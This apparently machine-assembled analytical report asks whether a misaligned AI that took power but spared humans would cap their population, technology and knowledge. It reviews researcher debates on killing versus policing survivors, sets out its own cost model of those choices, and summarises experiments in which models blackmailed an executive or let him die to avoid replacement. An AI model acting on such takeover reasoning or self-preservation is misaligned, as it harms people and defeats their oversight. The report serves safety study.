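# Whether a misaligned AI that spared humans would limit their growth and technology

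## The question and its terms

Many researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) expect machines to overtake humans at most kinds of thinking, and some fear that such machines could take control of the world. Most writing on this danger is about how likely it is and how to prevent it. Less of it covers what would happen to people afterwards. A common prediction is that everyone would die, but an AI in control might instead leave people alive. Survivors could recover, build things that threaten it (including a second AI), and use land and energy that it wants for something else. It would therefore have lasting reasons to limit their numbers, knowledge, technology and consumption. It is an open question how strict such limits would be, whether they would last, and what centuries of them would do to humanity.

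These questions have become more pressing. In the Hinton Lectures in November 2026, Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation who helped invent the training method behind modern chatbots, warned of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Christiano and Wiblin (2026) published the lectures as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. Two months earlier, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years at 15%, which he called a personal judgement.

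### Takeover and survivors

A misaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with what its makers intended and with human interests. Having a goal need not involve feeling or desire. The Cold Takes post *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, which aims at checkmate in the sense that it picks moves that fit a plan ending in checkmate. An AI can acquire unintended goals during training. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) repeats the example of an agent that earned reward when few unwatered tomatoes were visible, and learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Misalignment comes in degrees. As Thorstad notes, an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but few people would worry about it. A takeover requires a much larger divergence between the AI's goals and human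 interests.

A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. MIRI, a research institute that wants a worldwide halt to building such systems, includes economic, scientific and military ability in the definition it gives in *The Problem*, an introduction to the subject. *The Problem* suggests picturing, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at ten thousand times human speed.

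A takeover happens when a misaligned AI, whether one system or many acting together, gains effectively all power against human wishes. In Christiano's description, anyone who then tried to stop it, even a president, would be as ineffective as a private person trying to stop the US military. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, excludes cases in which AIs gain power by trading with humans and largely keep their side of the deals.

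Sparing means leaving at least some humans alive after a takeover, for whatever reason. Cold Takes says that defeat by AI could mean killing people or only "containing" them so that they cannot interfere. Estimates of how likely sparing is differ. Redwood Research, in notes it calls low-effort and very speculative, guesses that a takeover would kill about half of all living people in expectation. It also guesses that a takeover would cause extinction about a quarter of the time, which leaves survivors in roughly three cases out of four. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively, though that figure also includes the chance that a takeover happens at all.

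The question of what an AI would allow survivors to do is conditional on a takeover and on some humans surviving it, so someone who thinks either is very unlikely can still ask it.

### Why power serves most goals

Reasoning about whether such an AI would limit humans starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate ones. An AI cannot fetch coffee, make paperclips or prove theorems after someone switches it off. Energy, money, information and computers help with all three tasks, and so does being in a position where nobody can overrule the AI. MIRI points out that a chess program takes its opponent's pieces without any dislike of them, because captures reduce what the opponent can do next. If the idea holds, an observer can predict that an AI will have some reason to stay in power and gather resources,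 even without knowing its final goal.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes this precise by describing a position as the set of lotteries an agent can choose from there, where a lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. The agent's utility function assigns each outcome a number for how good the agent finds it. If position A offers every lottery that position B offers, and some more, then the highest expected utility the agent can reach from A is at least as high as from B, whatever its utility function, because in A it can always choose what it would have chosen in B.

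Real choices seldom nest this neatly, since most options open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can reliably predict the choices of an agent whose goals are unknown. This difficulty shrinks as an agent approaches absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better than absolute power for any goal, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. An AI that has completed a takeover is already close to absolute power, so the general argument is stronger for it than for AI systems in a crowded, competitive world.

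Thorstad objects that even if power would be useful to an AI, it does not follow that the AI would pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. To predict catastrophe, one must show that AIs would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity, and he finds that neither the informal arguments nor the leading theorem shows this. He also points to the moral understanding of language models. When he gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the sole aim of curing cancer quickly and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research, it refused and explained why. MIRI replies to evidence of this kind that a system can answer an ethics test as its developers wish without having human values. A chat about a hypothetical does not settle which of them is right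 about a system with real power.

The question assumes a takeover, which removes part of Thorstad's objection, since an AI that has taken over did pursue power that far. The rest of the objection still applies to what the AI does afterward. If killing everyone would have served the AI's main goal a little better but it spared them, then either it has some other concern or somebody else has given it a reason to hold back. The same concern might keep it from imposing harsh limits, or it might extend only to keeping people alive.

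### Two senses of power, three kinds of loss

Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, distinguishes power over others, roughly the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not, from power to do things, the capacity for a broad range of actions. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer gains wealth, and so gains power to do things, but the patients gain some too. Instrumental convergence is a claim about power to do things, and an AI could in principle have an enormous amount of that power without taking any from humans. Instrumental convergence therefore does not by itself imply that an AI would restrict anyone.

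The missing step is a conflict of aims. Tarsney observes that when agents want different things and will not defer to each other, power becomes at least partly rivalrous, meaning that one agent can secure its preferred outcome only if the other cannot prevent it. Bales distinguishes several ways humans could lose.

Domination is being subject to someone's illegitimate power. A good basketball coach has power over the players, but with their consent and for their benefit, so the coach does not dominate them. Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a decent daily life, with food, shelter, friends and meaningful work. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the course of civilisation.

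People can suffer one of these losses without the others. Bales imagines humans keeping most of Earth while AIs take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. The people on Earth might live well and run their own affairs, but they would have no say in nearly everything that happened. Most writers on the subject would call them disempowered, if disempowerment means a lasting loss of the power to decide one's own future, whether or not one survives. Christiano and Wiblin also say in the lectures that a takeover ends human self-determination even if nobody dies. Survivors would therefore be disenfranchised from the start. How much they could still do is uncertain and depends on why the AI restricts them.

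### Two motives for limits

The security motive is to limit humans because they might endanger the AI, either directly or by building a rival AI, meaning a later system whose goals conflict with those of the AI in power. The resource motive is to limit humans because they use matter, energy or space that the AI wants. MIRI lists the two separately, as "competition for control" and "resource extraction", and they depend on different facts.

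The strength of the security motive depends on how dangerous humans are. Bales argues that an AI might remove the threat by keeping people away from a few dangerous technologies, much as governments already do with private citizens. He adds that a sufficiently capable AI would have little to fear from humans and so little reason to control them. He thinks the case for control is strongest in a "Goldilocks zone", where the AI can overpower people but still has something to fear from them or to gain from their labour. The argument that a capable AI has little to fear works best for direct threats, because humans could build a rival AI stronger than themselves.

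The scope of an AI's goal also matters. An AI with a narrow goal, such as advising on one stock trade within the next minute, has no use for controlling civilisation. But if an AI's goal covers vast stretches of time and space and it tries to achieve that goal as fully as possible, it may treat even slight interference as a threat worth suppressing. Bales thinks it is an open empirical question whether AIs will have such goals.

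The resource motive applies even if humans pose no threat. Its strength depends on how much of the AI's time and resources humans take up, which is very little at their present scale. Redwood Research estimates that keeping people alive through an AI's industrial expansion would delay it by probably less than a month and use well under one billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. Even preserving the Earth's environment would probably take less than a billionth. A tiny amount of concern could therefore be enough for an AI to spare humans, but it might not be enough for the AI to do anything more for them. Redwood Research mentions an AI that boils the oceans and keeps its humans in a shelter.

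A reader's comment under the same notes illustrates the difference between survival and growth with a numerical example. Suppose an AI counts killing one person as a loss of 1 unit, values a star in human hands at 10 units, and values a star in its own hands at 1,000. Killing eight billion people would be as bad to it as losing eight million stars. It would spare them, because that loss is far more than the solar system is worth to it, though far less than everything within its reach. But it would give them no stars, because each one would be a net loss of 990 units. The commenter puts the probability of such an AI at about 1%, but the example shows that an AI could care about living people and have no interest in letting them expand.

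Tarsney's work suggests another reason why an AI could have one of the two motives without the other. An agent that finds most outcomes nearly ideal would use power mainly to prevent the few bad ones, while an agent that finds most outcomes poor would use it mainly to bring about the rare good ones. The first kind of AI might guard closely against a rival but otherwise leave the humans it spared plenty of room, whereas the second might want that room for itself.

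### Four kinds of cap

A cap is an enforced limit on human population, knowledge, technology or resources. All four have mild everyday versions. Fire rules limit how many people a hall may hold. An examination board keeps its questions secret until the morning of the test. A country may let anyone read about explosives but require a licence to make them, which limits the technology but not the knowledge. A fishing quota limits how much a crew may catch, whatever boat it owns.

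The security motive bears most directly on technology. Banning the most advanced computers would do more to prevent a rival AI than banning large families, because a thousand specialists with a data centre are more dangerous than ten billion people without one. The motive also gives some support to a cap on knowledge, since people who know how to build a forbidden machine may do so in secret. A larger population would mean more inventors and more places to watch, so the motive supports a cap on population too, but the support is weaker and less direct.

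The resource motive, by contrast, gives an AI reason to limit how much land and energy humans use, and to limit their population as far as each additional person uses more of them. It gives no reason to suppress knowledge, which itself uses no land or energy. It may even favour some new technology, since people with better farms and more efficient power plants can live on less. An AI concerned only with resources might therefore welcome inventions that an AI concerned only with security would forbid.

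Showing that an AI would ban advanced chips does not show that it would also hold humanity at a few million people or stop people from studying biology. The breadth of a cap matters too. A ban on one kind of machine could leave most of medicine and industry free to improve, while a ban on everything that might contribute to that machine could bring stagnation, meaning a lasting end to growth in knowledge, technology or living standards.

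Nobody has observed an AI takeover, so all the evidence on these points is indirect. Arguments and economic models can show which incentives an AI in power would have, given assumptions about its goals and strength, but they cannot establish what its goals would be. Experiments show how present AI systems, which do not rule anyone, behave in situations that researchers construct. Proposals for guardian AIs and for treaties against dangerous ones show how much an enforcer would have to watch and forbid. History shows how limits worked when humans imposed them on other humans, but those rulers died, quarrelled among themselves and were no cleverer than the people they ruled.

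## The dispute over whether an AI would kill humans or police them

The security motive gives an AI in power a reason either to kill the humans it has defeated or to police them, which means leaving them alive but watching them and stopping forbidden projects. Researchers argued about this choice in 2023 on LessWrong, a forum with a long history of debate about AI risk, and some gave rough numerical estimates.

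### The case for killing

Nate Soares of MIRI started the argument with a short post, *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He was responding to people who expect an AI to leave humans alone because it has no particular reason to attack them. He later clarified that he meant an AI that is truly indifferent to humanity.

Most of the post is about the resource motive. Soares recalls, from an old calculation he had not rechecked, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day of sunlight on the same area. An AI could use the extra energy to launch its space probes a little sooner. The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so probes that leave earlier can reach more of them. The Sun holds far more energy than the biosphere, but an indifferent AI can take both, and it will take the biosphere as long as the energy there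 exceeds the energy needed to collect it. Even if it left the biosphere alone, taking all of the Sun's light would freeze the Earth.

Soares then gives a separate reason, the rival-AI argument. People who have just built one superintelligence could build another. They might stand no chance against the first AI by themselves, but their next AI could be a problem for it. The first AI could try to protect everything it owns from whatever humans come up with, but Soares thinks it would find killing them easier. In a footnote, he rejects policing on the same grounds, because the AI would need pervasive monitoring that could detect and shut down every attempt to build a competitor while the people being watched did their best to subvert it.

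The rival-AI argument would hold even for an AI with no use for the biosphere, and even if humans had no weapon that could hurt it, because the danger lies in what they might build later. But the argument only compares how hard it is to kill humans with how hard it is to police them. An AI that gets nothing from human survival would choose the easier option, however small the difference. If it would like people to survive, even slightly, the size of the difference matters, and Soares does not estimate it.

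Soares doesn't expect an AI to enjoy having humans around, because he believes that making it care about them even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. An AI that did enjoy having humans around would keep them, as some people keep horses. Horse numbers fell sharply after the car arrived, and he thinks the horses that remain are there because some people enjoy having them.

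### The price of sparing people

Christiano replied under the post that the question needed numbers. He guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, mostly by saving time. Industry growing as fast as possible would ruin the climate and kill many people as a by-product, and keeping the Earth livable might slow the expansion by roughly a month. He called the energy in the biosphere a rounding error compared with that delay.

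For comparison, he put a trillionth of humanity's resources at about $100 a year for the whole species. People willingly spend far more than that on protecting the environment and on respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. He argued that if sparing humans takes so few resources, even a tiny preference for or against their survival will outweigh them, so the debate should be about whether an AI would have such a preference.

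Christiano took the same view of the security motive, but conceded that a weak AI might find killing most humans the easiest way to win a conflict with them. He thought humans would pose a negligible danger to a very powerful AI. He wrote that even a moderately advanced civilisation could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources to bring the chance of being seriously inconvenienced by humanity well below one in a billion.

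Christiano still put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, mostly for reasons other than indifference. He thought the most likely reason was war between AI systems. The AIs as a group would gain almost nothing by expanding a few days sooner, but a single AI that moved a few days before its competitors could end up with a much larger share. An AI in such a race might be unable to accept any delay for the sake of humans. He also mentioned AIs that are impatient, that want to turn the Earth in particular into a data centre, or that simply dislike people.

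Soares expected one AI to pull ahead so quickly that resource wars would be short. He granted that an AI might well care a little about something resembling humans, but he thought it would then build its own improved version of them, just as people who wanted to preserve nature might re-engineer it to end the suffering of wild animals. He did not think humanity would have survived if an improved copy replaced it.

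Carl Shulman, another researcher who writes about the long-run effects of AI, objected to how Soares described the danger. Most people, he wrote, care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, so nobody should tell them that death is nearly certain unless it is. Soares agreed that he should not say "humanity will die" if he meant that people would be confined to the solar system and "shackled forever to a low tech level", but he thought that outcome unlikely. Shulman answered that he had something close to it in mind, though it was more a matter of humans getting a small share of resources. He said the AI could avoid confining them to the solar system or to low technology, and that this too would take few of its resources.

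This is the only point in the exchange where either Soares or Shulman discussed a lasting cap on technology, and neither expected one. Soares thought a cap was unlikely because he expected people to be dead, while Shulman thought it was unnecessary because he believed an AI could spare the resources to be more generous.

His reason, given in reply to the footnote about monitoring, was that an AI could assign several superintelligent police to every human. Running them would take little energy compared with keeping the human alive, and the total would be far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources. The police could also run the human habitat and its technical infrastructure. They would need no special design, because they would be copies of the secure machines the AI used everywhere else.

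A rough calculation supports him on how little energy policing would take. Suppose each person had ten guards and each guard used 1,000 watts, about ten times what a human body uses. Guards for eight billion people would then draw 8 × 10¹³ watts, which is about a fifth of a trillionth of the Sun's output, and the AI could reach many other stars.

The calculation does not cover how well the guards would do their job, which was at least half of Soares's worry. Shulman describes them as impregnable but does not argue for it, and the difficulty of their job would depend on what it takes to build a rival AI and how easily people could hide the work. If he is right about their quality, however, policing could largely replace caps. For example, a government that inspects every chemistry laboratory once a decade has to ban dangerous reagents outright. If it had a competent guard in every laboratory,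 it could permit the reagents and stop the one experiment in a million meant as an attack.

### How dangerous a human-built rival would be

Later commenters under the same post questioned whether humans could build anything a superintelligence would need to fear. One argued that the AI in power would be far better than humans at building the next generation of AI, so people working alone could never catch up, and that the AI should worry more about whether its own successors will share its goals. On this view, humans are a real danger only during a transition period, while the AI's control is incomplete.

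Another commenter pointed out that an AI can have more than one problem at a time. The first replied that later human-built AIs would matter only if intelligence has a ceiling somewhat above the human level, because the AI in power would then soon stop improving and a later one could catch up. Otherwise, the AI in power would keep extending its lead, and a rival that started ten years later would be ten years behind an AI that was improving much faster.

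Even with a ceiling, the two AIs would be very unequal. A new AI as clever as the old one would start with whatever hardware people had managed to hide, against an opponent that controlled the planet's industry and perhaps other planets too. To be a threat, it would need an attack that takes far fewer resources than the defence against it. Nobody in the thread says whether one exists. An AI in power might not know either, and it would have to decide what to do about humans before encountering such a rival.

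Another comment proposes that an AI could remove the danger without killing anyone directly by destroying all human technological infrastructure. The commenter writes that people have changed little biologically in 200,000 years, and that eight billion cavemen would not build a superintelligence any time soon. Destroying the infrastructure would be the harshest possible cap on technology. The commenter admits that it might also kill most people, since most depend on global supply chains for food. So even if an AI does not aim to kill people, how many survive depends partly on how it imposes a cap and how much warning it gives.

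### Greenblatt's estimates

In his 2025 Redwood Research notes, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that a takeover would kill about half of all people in expectation and cause extinction about 25% of the time. By extinction he means that the takeover leads to the death of every human within 300 years. These extinction cases contribute about 25 percentage points to the expected death toll. In the other three quarters of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average, which adds roughly another 25 points.

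He divides the deaths by cause. The largest is industrial expansion, which he gives a 15% chance of killing everyone and a 25% chance of killing at least a high fraction of people. He starts from an 85% chance that the AI has some small motivation to keep humans alive, either because it cares about them or because someone else will reward it for doing so. He then allows a 20% chance that a small motivation is not enough, since the AI might be impatient, might be racing other AIs, or might never act on so minor a priority. That leaves about a 70% chance that a small motivation exists and is enough. He raises the odds of survival slightly because he sees perhaps a 30% chance that the motivation is large, meaning more than a thousandth of everything the AI cares about.

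An AI's desire to kill people, or to alter them so much that it amounts to killing them, adds about 4% to the chance of extinction. The remaining deaths come from the struggle for power. Greenblatt guesses that if industrial expansion does not wipe everyone out, the takeover itself kills about a quarter of people in expectation, with a 5% chance of extinction.

Greenblatt includes in that last group any killing the AI does afterwards to stay in power. An AI that has won without becoming fully dominant is still at least slightly threatened by humans, and exterminating most of them might improve its odds "slightly or significantly". He thinks an extremely small amount of concern for humans could be enough to prevent deaths from industrial expansion but probably not enough to prevent these killings for security. This is because the AI would lose less than a billionth of its resources by delaying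 the expansion, while an AI with a shaky hold on power might raise its odds of keeping everything by a percentage point or more, which is over ten million times as much.

Some of Greenblatt's readers thought he had underrated the danger. One wrote that an AI only a little smarter than humanity as a whole would have to worry about people launching missiles, sabotaging its equipment or building a competing AI. The reader argued that once the AI had enough robots to do without human labour, releasing a lethal virus would make every later step of its plan simpler. Greenblatt replied that human coups are surprisingly bloodless and that avoiding bloodshed is often the plotters' best strategy. A second reader objected that coup leaders avoid killing people because they want a population to rule, which an AI would not need.

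Greenblatt's better argument was about timing. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario of AI takeover, the AI builds up its position slowly while people cooperate with it. Killing many people early would provoke a response and make the outcome less certain. By the end, the AI has already won, so killing them hardly affects its prospects. Greenblatt also asked how much an AI would gain by killing 90% of people when it could kill 30%, and noted that restraint might help it keep human allies for a while. If he is right, the period in which mass killing would really help an AI keep power could be short or might never come.

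All these figures are guesses, and Greenblatt has revised his. In a later comment he raised the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of all people to about 35%, and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%. He also gave only about a 35% chance that AIs would care enough, for their own reasons, to use more than a ten-billionth of their resources to keep humans alive. He was more hopeful about trade with outside parties, such as aliens the AI might meet who might want humans preserved. He thought it about 75% likely that such trade would give an AI enough incentive, provided that the AI cared about it and nobody offered more for a different outcome.

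### Whether a low price is a reason to pay

The replies to Soares rely heavily on how few resources an AI would give up by sparing people. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), MIRI founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that an AI would not spare people just because the sacrifice was small. He imagines an AI that builds a Dyson shell, a layer of collectors around the Sun that catches all its light. Earth covers about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sky as seen from the Sun, so the AI would lose that share of the sunlight if it left a gap for Earth. The same share of French luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Yudkowsky observes that Arnault refuses if you ask him for that amount.

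Offering something in return does not help much. Yudkowsky compares it to selling Arnault a biscuit for $77. Even if the biscuit is worth more than that to Arnault, he will not pay $77 if he can buy one for less elsewhere. A superintelligence could likewise use fewer resources to get the same thing from another source, unless human work turns out to have some special value to it.

Yudkowsky is right that the small amount of resources needed to spare humans is not in itself a reason for an AI to do it, but Christiano did not claim that it was. He said that minds with many messy preferences tend to spend trillionths of their resources on all sorts of things, and that human survival could easily be one of them. Arnault turns down most requests for $77 and presumably still spends $77 on many things he barely cares about. The story about him therefore gives no evidence about whether human survival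 would be one of the things an AI spends resources on, which is the question that matters.

The two sides also measure what the AI would lose by sparing humans against different totals. Yudkowsky compares the loss with the Sun's output, while Greenblatt and Christiano compare it with everything the AI could ever reach, including a vast number of other stars. By the second standard, the AI loses practically nothing by leaving a gap in the shell around one star, and its main loss comes from the delay at the beginning.

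A reader of Greenblatt's notes made a similar objection that is harder to answer. Suppose someone values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents. That person buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI that likes human survival a little but likes other uses of resources more might devote no resources to humans. Even a billionth of everything within its reach could be a galaxy with a hundred billion stars, which the AI would prefer to use for something else.

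Greenblatt answered that he meant a different kind of caring, in which an agent spends a small fixed share of its wealth on something however rich it becomes. He thinks this is fairly natural, and points out that even people with quite utilitarian views would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The reader agreed that humans often behave this way but thought it a poor description of a typical agent trained by trial and error to collect reward.

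This strongly affects whether humans survive. Take the AI from the earlier example, which counts the deaths of eight billion people as equal to the loss of eight million stars. It would spare people if that meant giving up only the solar system. But if sparing them meant a delay that made it lose a galaxy of a hundred billion stars, it would kill them. An AI that sets aside a fixed billionth of its resources for human survival would give up the galaxy. Both AIs care about people a little, and a short conversation might not reveal which was which.

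### Killing, policing and freedom compared

None of these writers compared killing humans, policing them and leaving them free in a single calculation. The calculation below is this report's own, and its inputs are illustrative, chosen to match the sizes discussed in the dispute.

Measure everything as a share of the AI's total resources. Let v be the most that the AI would pay for humans to survive. Let h be the cost of their habitat, including any delay to the AI's expansion, and let m be the cost of policing them. Finally, let p be the added chance, compared with killing everyone, that policed humans or a rival AI of theirs take everything from it. A chance p of losing everything costs the AI a share p on average. If killing counts as zero, then policing is worth v − h − m − p, and the AI prefers it to killing when

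v > h + m + p.

For an indifferent AI, v is zero, so killing wins however small p is. Soares's conclusion follows in that case, and neither Christiano's figures nor Shulman's refute it. An AI that cares slightly might have a v of ten billionths. If h is one billionth, which is the upper end of Christiano's range and more than Greenblatt expects, and m is a trillionth, then policing beats killing only if p is below about nine billionths.

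The resources needed for policing hardly matter here. If policing took a thousand times as many, the highest chance of overthrow (p) that the AI would accept would fall only from nine in a billion to eight. The size of p matters much more. If it were one in a million, the AI would have to value human survival a hundred times more highly before it would spare humans. So Soares's question about antagonists at the rear is a better objection to policing than his point that monitoring is difficult, unless difficult monitoring is also unreliable. Christiano claims that a powerful AI could get p well below one in a billion. If he is right, an AI that cared this much about human survival would clearly prefer policing humans to killing them.

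The limit of nine in a billion also has to cover the whole time that humans survive. Spread evenly over a thousand years, it allows a risk of about nine in a trillion per year. No human police force or arms inspectorate has ever come near that standard. But the risk would probably be highest just after the takeover, while the AI was still building its industry and people still had their laboratories and data centres. Once the AI had spread to other stars, a rival on Earth could no longer take everything.

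Including the option of leaving people free requires two more quantities. Let q be the added chance that the AI loses everything if it does not police humans, and let f be the share of its resources it would give up for them to be free rather than policed. Leaving people free is worth v + f − h − q to the AI, and it beats policing when f + m is greater than q − p. The table shows four cases in billionths of the AI's resources, all with v = 10, h = 1 and m = 0.001.

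| Case | f | p | q | Worth of policing | Worth of freedom | The AI's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight care, reliable police | 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 7.999 | −991 | Policing |
| Slight care, unreliable police | 0 | 20 | 1,000 | −11.001 | −991 | Killing |
| Strong care for freedom | 2,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 7.999 | 1,009 | Freedom |
| Humans almost harmless, faint care for freedom | 0.01 | 0 | 0.001 | 8.999 | 9.009 | Freedom |

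If the AI places no value on freedom, it will leave people unpoliced only when policing would reduce its risk by less than a trillionth, which is the share of its resources that policing would use. Because policing uses so little, the AI can spare the resources to keep people alive, but it also has almost no reason to leave them unwatched. In the third case, the AI lets people go even though they are dangerous. With risks of that size, it would do so only if it valued their freedom at least about a hundred times as much as their survival.

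### How strict the policing would be

An AI that polices humans might watch everyone and forbid only one kind of project, or it might also ban computers, close universities and limit the population. Each added restriction is worthwhile to the AI if the reduction in its risk outweighs the resources needed for enforcement plus any value it places on the freedom people lose.

In the second case in the table, the police are unreliable, p is 20 billionths, and the AI kills everyone. Suppose a ban on all computers would bring p down to 5 billionths. Policing would then be worth about 4 billionths to the AI, and it would spare people if they lived without computers. An AI that cares slightly about humans can therefore spare them but impose strict caps, because without the caps it would not risk letting them live. If humans broke the ban, they would remove the AI's reason to spare them.

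The result changes if watching people is enough. Suppose that Shulman's guards bring p down to a trillionth when the only ban is on building a rival AI. Then no further cap can reduce the AI's risk by more than a trillionth. If the AI would give up even a ten-billionth of its resources for human freedom, and a cap on general science removed a tenth of that freedom, the AI would lose ten times as much from the cap as it could gain. It would therefore let people study and build almost anything, and its police would step in only on the rare occasion that someone started building a rival.

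If the AI gives no weight at all to what people want (f = 0), even a nearly harmless humanity has no such protection. Each extra cap gains the AI almost nothing but also takes away nothing it values, so the AI will impose any cap that is less of a burden to enforce than the tiny risk it removes. A very powerful AI gives up little by being lenient, but it has no reason to be lenient unless it has some concern for what people want.

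That concern could allow humans freedom but not growth. One commenter under Soares's post suggests that AIs trained on human culture may learn to respect others' boundaries. They would then leave existing people alone without wanting there to be more of them, and humanity might get only a virtual world in a tiny corner of the universe, with no prospect of anything larger.

The sum is least informative about population. If most of h is the delay to the AI's expansion, halving the population would reduce h only a little, because the Earth must stay habitable for four billion people just as it must for eight. But v may not depend much on population size either. An AI that wants the human species to continue could be fully satisfied with a few thousand people on an island, who would be much easier to watch, while an AI that cares about each living person could not. The two would treat the present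 population very differently, even if both would give up ten billionths for human survival.

An AI with narrow concerns could use even fewer resources by scanning people's brains and keeping the scans. Greenblatt estimates that keeping humans only as digital minds might take about a trillionth of resources, and if nobody runs the scans, they cannot build a rival. One of his readers argues that an AI hoping to trade with aliens might prefer scans because it could offer them to many more kinds of buyer and could rebuild the solar system later. With the numbers used above, storage would be worth almost the full ten billionths, compared with eight billionths for a living society under reliable police. The AI would keep living people only if it valued their continuing lives at least two billionths more than the scans.

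Greenblatt expects that much of an AI's effort to keep humans alive would come from wanting to satisfy their preferences, and most people would not choose storage. If he is right about the motive, the AIs that keep a living human society are mostly ones that care somewhat about what humans want, and people also want to learn, build things and have children. Such an AI has a reason to relax its limits on humans as they become less dangerous to it. An AI that keeps people alive for another reason, such as a buyer's demand for live specimens, would not have that reason and might keep the original limits for as long as they had no downside for it.

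## Experiments in which AI models face replacement by another model

The rival-AI argument assumes that an AI will treat another AI with different goals as a threat and act against the people who could build one. Researchers have put current language models in fictional situations where another AI is about to replace them, or where they decide whether another AI keeps running.

### The 2025 blackmail study

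Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several developers in a fictional company. Each model acted as an agent that could read all the company's email and send messages without approval. In the main version, researchers instructed the model to serve American interests. It then read that the company was adopting a more global outlook, and that an executive would replace it that day with a newer system that shared this outlook. Other emails revealed that the executive was having an affair. No instruction suggested blackmail, but Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs.

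The researchers then tested the two pressures separately. One version kept the replacement but gave the model no goal, and described the successor as a better performer with exactly the same priorities. Another kept the conflict over American interests but guaranteed that Alex would stay in service. In that version, the model could leak secret blueprints to a competitor that seemed to share Alex's goal. With neither pressure, the only harmful act was one leak by one model in a hundred runs.

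| Model | Blackmail: replacement and goal conflict | Blackmail: replacement, same goals | Leaking: goal conflict, no replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| Average of all 16 models | 62% | 33% | 60% |

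The version in which the successor shares the model's goals mainly tests self-preservation, because a model that pursues only those goals has no reason to resist a successor that will pursue them more effectively. Many models resisted anyway. Some wrote that they could not verify the successor's priorities, so concern about a rival may have contributed. The leaking version involves no second AI and shows only that a model may act against its employer to pursue an assigned goal.

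That leaves only the first version with a declared rival. Its average blackmail rate is 29 percentage points higher than in the version with a like-minded successor, but the model in the first version also has an assigned goal that its employer opposes. The leaking results suggest that this conflict can cause a lot of harmful behaviour without any rival, so the 29 points may have little to do with the other AI. A controlled test of the premise would keep the assigned goal and the employer's opposition, and change only the successor's goals.

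The study does fit the security motive in one respect, since the models acted against the human who was about to install the other AI. In a more extreme version, Kyle was trapped in a room with too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the call for help. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 94% of runs and Claude Opus 4 in 65%, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did. But the threat from Kyle was hours away at most. An AI that caps human technology would be acting against a threat that might be decades away, and Anthropic says its experiments did not explore preventive action against a danger that is not yet imminent.

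Critics mainly object that the scenario is contrived, and Anthropic largely concedes this. Its researchers removed the harmless options, put the incriminating facts close together, and rewrote the prompts until two Claude models misbehaved. The models might also have recognised a test and played along. Anthropic cites in response a run in which Claude Opus 4 first had to say whether its situation was real. It resorted to blackmail in 55% of the cases where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was a test. This is decent evidence that the model was not playing along, though Anthropic accepts that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

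### Retests on newer models

Most of the models that researchers have retested do not blackmail anyone in the original scenario. Where the sources specify which version of the scenario they used, the table compares results from versions with both a replacement and a goal conflict.

| Model family | 2025 study | 2026 retests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Opus 4: 96% | Every model since Haiku 4.5: 0% |
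| GPT | GPT-4.1: 80% | GPT-5.4-nano: none in a few runs |
| Grok | Grok 3 Beta: 80% | Grok 4.1 Fast: none in a few runs |
| Qwen | Qwen3-235B: 9% | Qwen 3.5 27B: 76%; Qwen 3.5 9B: 0% |
| Llama | Llama 4 Maverick: 0% | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B: 0% |

The Claude result comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026. The GPT and Grok results come from *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), which used only three runs per condition. A model that blackmails in a third of runs would still have about a 30% chance of showing no blackmail in three. *Narration-of-Thought* concludes that a real test needs harder and less public scenarios. The Qwen and Llama figures come from *TrustMI* (Lasnier, Froger and colleagues, 2026), which also found no blackmail in two Olmo models. The Qwen 3.5 27B result shows that blackmail has not disappeared from newer systems. The Llama models in *TrustMI* are older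 than the one in the 2025 study, so their results can't show whether newer models have improved.

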